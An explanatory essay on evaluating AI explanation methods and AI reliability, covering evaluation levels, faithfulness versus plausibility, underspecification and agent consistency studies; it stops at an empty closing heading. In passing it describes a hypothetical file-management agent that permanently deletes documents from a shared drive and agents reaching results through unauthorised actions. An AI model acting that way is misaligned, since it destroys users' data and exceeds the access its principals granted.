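# Matching the evaluation of an explanation method to the claim it makes

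## What explanation methods claim and the 2017 advice on testing them

An explanation method is a procedure that produces a statement, score or picture meant to show why an AI model gave an output or how the model works inside. Researchers develop them because most current AI models, especially neural networks, learn their behaviour from data. Nobody writes the rules a network uses to turn an X-ray into a diagnosis, and the numbers that training leaves inside the network, often billions of them, cannot be read as rules. The field is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

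Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a reader can follow them from top to bottom. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called this property transparency and contrasted it with post-hoc explanation, which extracts information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models.

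### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrated the idea with a model that predicts flu: sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Their method, LIME, experiments on the model from outside. It makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, by deleting words at random) and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the words to those outputs, looking for the weights that make

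Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. Here f(z) is the model's output on the altered copy z, g(z) is the output of the simple sum, and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original input. A limit on the number of words keeps the sum short enough to read. The fitted weights are the explanation. Colouring the words or pixels by weight turns them into a heatmap, which authors who work with images often call a saliency map.

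A language model can also explain its answer in words. If asked whether 17 boxes of 6 eggs hold more than 100 eggs, it may write that 17 times 6 is 102 and then answer yes. A reader will naturally assume that the model used this calculation to reach its answer. Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought. Lipton had already described an older system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, described the strategy in words. The second model learned to write what people would write, which might not match what the first model did.

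Researchers use other methods to examine the inside of the network. As a network processes an input, its layers produce lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active units from a large set. Researchers hope that each unit has one meaning, and might find, for example, one that is active almost only on passages about the weather. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. One much-studied circuit completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with the correct name, "Anna".

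These internal methods support claims of different strength. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift from asking whether the network encodes a property, to asking whether a component causes a behaviour, to asking what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. A probe can test only whether a property is encoded, and a network may encode information about tense without ever using it.

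Research and practice favour different kinds of explanation method. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer set questions about 617 explanation papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 31% of the papers as covering methods that look for concepts in a model, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% as covering feature attribution. These figures are approximate because the team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about 71% reported feature attribution, and together they named 16 different techniques for it.

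### Four claims in one heatmap

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the held-out test messages. For one message, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, and they concluded that neither the classifier nor its test score deserved trust.

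A researcher who publishes that heatmap may be claiming any of four things. The first is that the map shows what the classifier used, so deleting "Posting" should push the output towards Christianity. The second is that people understand the map, so someone who has studied it can predict what the classifier will do with a different message containing the same word. The third is that people make better decisions with the map, for instance by rejecting a classifier they would have adopted based on the 94% alone. The fourth is that the method is reliable, so a second run with different random deletions, or a run on a message that differs by a comma, should yield nearly the same map. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel of an image can produce a very different saliency map.

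Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested decisions and reported that non-experts with LIME could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In the roughly half that gave people an explanation, the explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. An average over many tasks does not refute a success on one of them, but it means we cannot assume that a heatmap will help people decide just because it is correct or they understand it.

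The reasons authors give for wanting explanations are just as loose. Lipton found that many wanted trust, but that trust could mean confidence in a model's accuracy (in which case a sufficiently accurate model would need no explanation), a feeling of ease, or willingness to hand over control. Others hoped for clues about causes in the world, information useful to a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. Some worried about whether a model would still work under new conditions. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should fix a specific definition,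 and that a post-hoc method needs a clear objective and evidence that it meets that objective.

### Why the property of interest resists measurement

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim of Google Brain discussed what kind of evidence should support an explanation method's claims. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, and then asked when people need it. Often they don't. Ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance all run without explanations, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because people have studied and used the system long enough to have good reason to trust it.

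In their account, the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, meaning that the people who set a system its task cannot fully state what they want from it. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as they do when estimating a missile's position. Nobody can list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail, or fully define a fair loan decision. A clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. In such cases people fall back on explanation, hoping that seeing the system's reasoning will let them check whether it is safe or fair.

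A researcher can measure accuracy by counting right answers, but has nothing equivalent to count when the aim is a kind of safety or fairness that nobody has managed to formalise. That is why someone asked for an explanation. The researcher therefore has to test the explanation indirectly, such as through a person's performance at a task or a measurable stand-in.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that, up to 2017, evaluation had largely rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few terms, and then built the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not dismiss either approach, since both had face validity. In the slides for their conference tutorial, *Interpretable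 Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), Kim admitted to having made such claims in her own work. But they objected that this kind of evaluation leaves comparisons unanswerable. A model with few features and a model that explains by pointing to a few typical examples are both sparse (they use few elements), but calling them sparse doesn't establish which is easier to understand. In the tutorial, they made the point more bluntly by asking whether a model with 5 units would save more patients than a model with 10.

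### Three levels of evaluation

To replace intuition with evidence, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task. The best test of a system meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease is to have doctors make diagnoses with it. The paper also describes a homework-hint system, which a researcher would judge by students' scores on a later test, and a tool for correcting the outlines of objects in microscope images, which users would try on those images. Experts may also do a shortened or partial version of the task. This level suits a researcher with a concrete application in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim say it requires high standards of experimental design and a comparison with how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

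Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task that preserves the essence of the application. Participants can be lay people, so the study is cheaper and can be larger. They may choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). In forward simulation, the right answer is the model's actual output, even when it is wrong, because the test evaluates the explanation rather than the prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level for general questions about explanations, such as which kind people understand best under severe time pressure.

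Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher scores methods on a proxy, a formal definition of interpretability that can be measured in place of interpretability itself. A typical study shows that a new method gives sparser models than its rivals. Proxies are most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models or the measure, for instance in human-grounded experiments, which is the strictest condition of the three types of evaluation. The paper notes in brackets that both of its examples assume such experiments.

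Doshi-Velez and Kim then loosen this condition, allowing that proxies may also suit a method that is "not yet mature" or a case where human experiments would be unethical. The ethical exception is narrow, but almost any new method qualifies as immature, and they give no point at which this exception ends. Of the 617 papers Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 11% included a user study. The tutorial ordered the levels from low cost and low validity to high cost and high validity. How well results at the low end predict results at the high end is an empirical question that the 2017 paper listed as open.

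*XALIGN* (2026), a study of tools for reading AI explanations, still uses the three levels. It places its own evaluation, in which domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset, closest to the application-grounded level. The fit is looser than for a study in which doctors perform diagnoses, because interpreting an explanation is not the work that the explanation is supposed to help with.

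### The recommendation and its comparison

Doshi-Velez and Kim close the paper with advice to researchers, beginning with the principle that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." They say that if a contribution concerns a particular application, readers should expect a test in that application or a human experiment on a closely related task. If it concerns better optimisation of a class of models under some definition of interpretability, functionally grounded measures are enough. They present this as ordinary practice in machine learning, where researchers show that a game-playing program beats a human player and report a general method's results on many benchmarks.

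Doshi-Velez and Kim support this with a comparison, saying that one would be critical of "a reliability-oriented paper that only cites accuracy statistics". They do not argue for the comparison, either here or in the paper's first version, *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), which has the same sentence. The closest they come to giving a reason is much earlier in the paper, in a list of qualities people want from AI systems, where they describe reliability and robustness together as whether algorithms reach certain levels of performance "in the face of parameter or input variation". Accuracy is the share of test cases a system gets right, and a single accuracy figure need not involve any variation. The rest of the argument depends on what a test set can and cannot represent.

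The two matches also leave out claims about the model itself, such as the claim that a heatmap shows what the classifier used. Someone who makes this claim is not claiming to help in an application or to have optimised a class of models. The three levels have no obvious place for it either, because they sort tests by their human participants.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. The newsgroup heatmap shows how much the two can differ. "Posting", "Host" and "Re" are implausible grounds for classifying a message as atheist, but the map was valuable because the classifier appeared to use them. A method that highlighted "God" and "church" instead would have seemed more plausible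 but hidden the fault.

In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test faithfulness. People who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only report whether it matches their own idea of good reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation without human participants, makes a similar point about visual explanations. A person who judges them by visual plausibility reaches a correct conclusion in only one of the scenarios it describes.

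Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust predictions that come with highlighted content words and discount the others, so they make better decisions. The system would pass an application-grounded test, which is the correct result if the claim is that people decide better with it, but every explanation misstates what the model used. The case is artificial, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

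An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention explanations that correctly identify a change that would reverse a decision, but the change is to the applicant's age, which the applicant cannot change. They also describe a heatmap that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram, but gives no information about risk or what to do next. They regard faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely enough.

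An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers kept finding such inputs and declaring one method after another unfaithful, and they expected this to continue indefinitely under a yes-or-no standard. They called instead for measures of the degree of faithfulness, so that a researcher could say a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a region of inputs, even if it fails elsewhere.

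## Why accuracy figures do not support a claim of reliability

Doshi-Velez and Kim compare a mismatch between evaluation and claim to a reliability paper that reports only accuracy. Such a paper doesn't support its claim because an accuracy figure is an average over one collection of cases, usually with one run per case. Reliability concerns what happens when the cases, the conditions or the run change, and two systems with the same average can respond very differently to those changes.

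### What the two words measure

Most machine learning studies draw their test cases at random from the data collected for training, so their accuracy figures describe performance on more data of the same kind.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. To apply this definition, an evaluator must specify what counts as a failure, how often the system will meet each kind of demand, and which conditions are covered. An accuracy figure fixes all three by default. Failures are wrong answers, demands occur in the same proportions as in the test set, and other conditions and later dates are not covered.

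Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the engineering definition of reliability to AI and conclude that average benchmark accuracy measures only what a system can do. They count a system as having failed if it reaches the right result through an unauthorised action, and as having succeeded if it detects that its evidence is incomplete and hands the case to a person. They add that evidence of reliability holds only for the configuration tested, so changing the model, prompt or tool requires retesting the affected parts.

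### Errors that fall on one group

Suppose two classifiers read chest X-rays, and both are right on 95% of a test set in which 5% of the images come from portable machines. Classifier A makes errors at the same rate on images from portable machines and on the rest, while classifier B gets every image from a portable machine wrong and all the others right. If the hospital then buys more portable machines, and they produce 40% of its images, A is still right 95% of the time, but B's accuracy falls to 60%.

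In general, overall accuracy is

a = Σ π_g · a_g

where π_g is the share of cases in group g and a_g is the accuracy on that group. The test result gives the value of this sum for one set of shares. Many combinations of group accuracies produce the same value, and they give different results once the shares change. The example is also generous to the test, because it assumes that the accuracy within each group stays the same after the hospital buys the machines.

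Overall accuracy sets a minimum for accuracy on any group of test cases, but the minimum falls as the group gets smaller. If overall accuracy is a and a group makes up a share π of the test cases, accuracy on that group must be at least 1 − (1 − a)/π. At 95% overall, the system must be right on at least 75% of a group that makes up a fifth of the cases, and on at least half of a group that makes up a tenth. It could be wrong on every case in a group that makes up 5% or less, because the group is no larger than the overall error rate.

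Ordinary training can produce models with hidden differences like classifier B's. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Incidental details, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, then determine which model it returns. In their account, a held-out test is evidence only of a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

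A simple epidemic model with two unknowns illustrates the problem: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.2 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. Yet about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak with the two-day infection, and about 15% with the ten-day infection. Because both versions fit the early case counts equally well, checking against those counts can't show which forecast is right.

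D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the usual test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, average accuracy was 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's rank on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

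The size of the effect depended on the condition. When the team brightened the images instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 0.3 points. It was 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. But copies with similar accuracies can still make different errors. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

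The medical results support the same conclusion but rest on less data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference. They also trained ten copies of a model for skin conditions and compared accuracy across skin types. The variation exceeded what they would expect by chance for only one of the four types they tested (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, and they called the analysis exploratory.

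Their language experiment examined a behaviour that accuracy does not measure. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then used sentences about people in various professions to measure how far each version relied on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Comparing accuracies could not have identified the version that relied least on stereotypes.

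A good test score can mislead for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so a model that used it would score higher on held-out images from the same source. But a model meant to help doctors diagnose lesions will be used on lesions that no one has marked yet. In such a case, picking the model with the highest test score selects the one that depends most on the ink.

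### Success on one run and on the next

Two customer service agents each complete 80% of their tasks in a test with one run per task. The steady agent always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any task on each run, independent of its other runs. If we pick a task at random and run it five times, the chance that all five runs succeed is 80% for the steady agent and 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for the erratic agent.

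A company deploying the steady agent could find out which tasks it fails on and give those to staff, but this would not work with the erratic agent. Researchers often score repeated runs with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure favours the erratic agent, which scores 99.97% with five attempts, while the steady agent still scores 80%. A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed and gives the figures above, 80% for the steady agent and 33% for the erratic one.

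Rabanser and colleagues compared real agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks in many steps. They argue that the classical definition of reliability does not transfer directly to agents, because nobody can list in advance all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet. They instead measured four properties that recur in the safety practices of aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control.

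| Property | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Share of five runs that succeed, for each task |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Accuracy with reworded instructions divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Stated confidence compared with actual success |
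| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious is the harm? | A language model's review of the full record of actions |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and 24 of its original 50 tasks had errors, such as wrong answer keys, so they used only the other 26.

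Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the team switched off the deliberate randomness in how a language model chooses its words, so the results may overstate how consistent the agents are in ordinary use. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made the tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and asked the agents how confident they were.

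For each task, they scored the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The steady agent would score 1. Over a very large number of runs, the erratic agent would score 0.36, but over five runs it would score about 0.49 on average, because five runs often agree by luck.

Readers of the February 2026 preprint found a mistake in an earlier version of this formula, which gave a score of 0 to every task with any disagreement between runs. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Because of the mistake, those figures were roughly the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. With the corrected formula and the newer models, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores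 from 0.55 to 0.87.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents coped well with failing tools but differed much more in how they handled reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

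Agents with similar accuracy provide some of the best evidence that accuracy does not establish reliability. The tracker lists three with overall accuracies of 50.3%, 49.9% and 52.8%. Their outcome consistency scores were 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. In the same order, they kept 96%, 87% and 76% of their accuracy when the team reworded the instructions. The agent with the least consistent outcomes therefore lost the smallest share of its accuracy to rewording. A buyer would have to decide whether consistency or robustness to rewording matters more, and the overall accuracy figures measure neither.

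However, consistency is not valuable in itself. The least accurate agent on the list completed 16.7% of its tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it failed on the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that users of a brainstorming tool want different ideas on each run.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some claims of reliability concern events that a test of ordinary size would probably miss. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent test. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

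p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. The aviation industry aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Safety engineers therefore also study the ways a system can fail and estimate how likely each is.

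The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Five runs of one task are not five independent tests of how an agent will handle new tasks, which limits what τ-bench can show about safety. Rabanser and colleagues report that the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones and that severe violations were rare. But even if an agent committed no severe violations on any of the 26 tasks, its rate of severe violations on new tasks of the same kind could be as high as 11%.

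Accuracy also counts all failures equally. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. An accuracy test would not distinguish them, however many tasks it included. Records from actual use can help show such differences, but only if someone also records how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues observe that published reports of AI incidents rarely give this figure, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the number of incidents.

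A system that is always right is also consistent and has no failing subgroup, so these problems would shrink as accuracy approached 100%. At 99.9%, the erratic agent would complete a task five times in a row with a probability of 99.5%, and any groups on which a system failed completely could make up no more than a thousandth of the test cases. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working on their own in high-stakes settings would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there, though they present this as a forecast. Even an accuracy of 99.9% would describe only the conditions of the test, and a change like the hospital's new machines could still lower it.

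### How well accuracy predicts reliability

Accuracy is still informative. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on shifted data. It found strong correlations for several image collections, including satellite images, photographs of wild animals and variants of ImageNet. The correlations held across different network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. They were weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a collection of human tissue images.

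These results are consistent with the ResNet experiment because the two studies compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues included models of widely varying design and training, whereas the 50 ResNets had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Age predicts height very well among all the children in a school, but hardly at all among those born in the same month. Similarly, accuracy on familiar data can be a good guide for choosing between models when one is much better than another, but a poor guide when they are nearly equal.

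We also can't tell from a strong correlation how much accuracy a model will lose. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, BiT, a larger image classifier, was more accurate than ResNet-50 both on ordinary ImageNet photographs (86.2% against 75.9%) and on ObjectNet (52.0% against 25.9%). Their ranking stayed the same, but BiT lost 34 points and ResNet-50 lost 50. Part of the loss may reflect the choice of objects, since ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet. Predicting such losses from ordinary accuracy requires first measuring a range of models on the shifted data, and the prediction applies only to that shift.

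When the population changes, models' performance on the original population is sometimes only weakly correlated with their performance on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. All of them did about equally well on people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data. The rank correlation between their performance on that population and their performance on people outside it was only 0.135.

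The agent study has a similar complication. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, which is very high for two quantities that are supposed to be separate. As with the image classifiers, the accuracies cover a wide range, from 16.7% to 80.0%. Among the six agents above 65% accuracy, overall reliability varies only between 0.84 and 0.87, and the most accurate agent ranks third in reliability.

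Part of this correlation arises because accuracy directly raises the reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the measure of predictability in the overall score is one minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time and 0.35 if it were right 20% of the time, although in both cases its reports would be equally useless for telling which tasks it would get right.

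It is also hard to say how far reliability has lagged, because the two scales have no common unit. A ten-point gain in accuracy goes with a gain of about 0.026 on the reliability scale, but nobody has established how much 0.026 matters to a user. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability can lag accuracy and still be improving quickly, and that agents would reach full reliability in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, since they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The comparisons between agents of equal accuracy don't depend on a common unit or a forecast, so they are better evidence than the difference between the two trends.

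### The design of the test

A single average over familiar cases cannot support a claim of reliability, but accuracies measured in each condition the claim covers, and over repeated runs, can support a good part of one. Most of the evidence that accuracy is not enough itself consists of accuracy figures. D'Amour and colleagues found the difference among the 50 ResNets by measuring accuracy again on pixelated images. Rabanser and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, and calculate the consistency of outcomes from success rates on individual tasks. The fault in the paper that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined is therefore in the design of its test.

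In the X-ray example, reporting accuracy separately for ordinary and portable images would show that classifier B fails on the portable ones. If the accuracy within each group stays the same, we can also calculate the overall accuracy for any mixture of the two, which can never fall below the accuracy on the worse group. A hospital that plans to buy portable machines could then work out the effect on overall accuracy in advance.

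Each group needs enough cases of its own. In a test set of 1,000 X-rays, only 50 would come from portable machines. That is enough to reveal a classifier that gets all of them wrong. But if a classifier were right on 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on portable images would run from about 78% to 97%, which is too wide for most medical purposes. D'Amour and colleagues had only 109 images of one skin type, too few to describe the models' behaviour on it with any confidence.

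A researcher must also know which groups and conditions to test. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to look for problems: comparing subgroups within the existing test set, collecting or creating data from changed conditions, and altering single inputs in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. All three require someone to think of what might go wrong. If nobody thought to test a particular camera, a table of accuracies won't show how the system performs with it. The table also leaves out how much harm a failure does and whether the system warns of it.

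### The average score of an explanation method

Researchers often evaluate an explanation method with a single average too. For example, they might delete the words that each test message's heatmap highlights, measure how much the classifier's output changes, and report the mean. The formula for groups applies to this mean in the same way as it does to accuracy.

Suppose a method's heatmaps correctly show what the newsgroup classifier used for 95% of test messages, and the other 5% are the messages the classifier gets wrong. A developer looking for faults will study the classifier's mistakes more than its successes. If mistakes make up 40% of the heatmaps she reads, only 60% of those heatmaps are correct, and if she reads only mistakes, none are. The X-ray classifier failed because the hospital changed its machines. An explanation method can be less accurate in use than in testing without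 any such change, because people tend to want explanations for outputs that surprise them, and these may be a small part of the test set. A researcher who recommends a method for finding errors should therefore report its score on the errors separately.

Repeated runs matter for any method that involves chance, such as LIME, because an average based on one run per message doesn't show how much the heatmaps vary between runs. Stability scores measure this variation directly.

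Underspecification creates a further difficulty because researchers usually test an explanation method on a particular trained model. The 100 versions of BERT had nearly the same accuracy but relied on gender to different degrees. A faithful method should give different explanations for versions that work differently, even when they produce the same answer. A researcher who treats every such difference as instability will blame the method for a real difference between the models. A method that gave identical explanations for all 100 versions would look stable but be wrong about many of them. To claim that a method works for a kind of model, a researcher needs to test it on several trained copies and check each explanation against the copy that produced the output.

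## Writing the claim down before choosing a test

No experiment can confirm or refute the claim that LIME explains the newsgroup classifier, because the claim doesn't specify what LIME gets right, for which messages, or how often. A researcher who starts from such a claim can find a test that the method passes and decide afterwards that this was what "explains" meant. Writing the claim out in full before testing prevents this and usually shows which test is needed.

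### The parts of a claim

A claim may be about the model, the explanation, its reader, or the outcome of the reader's work. The four claims about the newsgroup heatmap include one of each kind.

| Subject | Claim | Quantity that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The classifier relied on the highlighted words | How much further its score falls when someone deletes the highlighted words instead of random ones |
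| The explanation | LIME's heatmaps do not depend on chance | Share of messages for which two runs highlight the same words |
| The person | Readers of the heatmaps understand the classifier | Difference in correct predictions of its output between people with and without heatmaps |
| The outcome | Teams with heatmaps adopt better classifiers | Difference in accuracy on new messages between classifiers chosen with and without heatmaps |

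The right-hand column lists estimands. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if someone could compute it exactly. An experiment with a limited number of messages or people can only estimate it.

The evaluator should also specify which inputs and models the claim covers. The inputs might be held-out messages from the same newsgroups or anything people post about religion next year. The model might be one trained classifier or any classifier trained in the same way. The evaluator should also specify whether the claim is about the average, every case or the worst case, because one bad heatmap refutes a claim about every message but not a claim about the average.

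With these choices made, the claim about the model might read: "For held-out messages that this classifier assigns to atheism, deleting the three words that LIME weights most highly lowers the atheism score by more, on average, than deleting three random words." The estimand is then

τ = average over x of [f(x without R) − f(x without T)]

where x is a message, f is the classifier's atheism score, T is the set of three words with the highest weights and R is a random set of three. If deleting T takes a message's score from 0.90 to 0.40 and deleting R takes it to 0.85, that message contributes 0.45 to the average. A value of zero or less would refute the claim. A researcher who thinks that beating random words is too easy can set a higher threshold in advance.

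Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to state the estimand of every quantitative study in terms that exist outside any statistical model. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, which applies their framework to decisions about foreign aid, lists what the statement needs: a hypothetical intervention, a quantity for each unit and a target population. In the formula above, these are the deletion, the difference for one message and the set of messages. Keeping the estimand separate from the method is especially important for explanations, because if a researcher defined a word's importance as the weight LIME gives it, LIME would be right by definition.

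### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The written claim must also include its causal strength. Joshi and colleagues use the three-rung ladder developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

On the lowest rung, association, a researcher only observes. She collects prompts, records whether the model refuses each one, and trains a probe to predict refusal from the activations in one layer. She is testing whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is refusal and h is the activations. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. For instance, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary and affect both these activations and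 the refusal by separate routes.

On the second rung, intervention, she replaces the layer's activations with values she chooses, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and checks whether the model refuses more or less often. Pearl's notation for this is p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means she set the value instead of observing it. A change in the refusal rate shows that intervening on this layer affects refusal under the conditions she tested, but other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

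On the third rung, the counterfactual one, she asks about a past run. The model complied with a particular jailbreak, and she wants to know what change to its activations would have made it refuse. A good answer supports a claim about that run only, so the top rung does not give the most general claims. Extending the answer to other prompts requires a structural model, which describes how the relevant variables affect each other.

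Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable with current methods, because a researcher must specify what stays fixed while one thing changes. This may be too strict for claims about a single activation. A researcher who fixes any randomness can run the same prompt again with only that activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims that name a concept are harder to verify. To say that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must know which change to the activations amounts to recognition and affects nothing else.

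Some methods are also hard to place on the ladder. Joshi and colleagues class feature attribution, including LIME, as association and changes to a prompt as intervention. But LIME also changes the input, by deleting words, so its results are evidence about the effects of those deletions, though not about what happens inside the network.

### Three sentences rewritten

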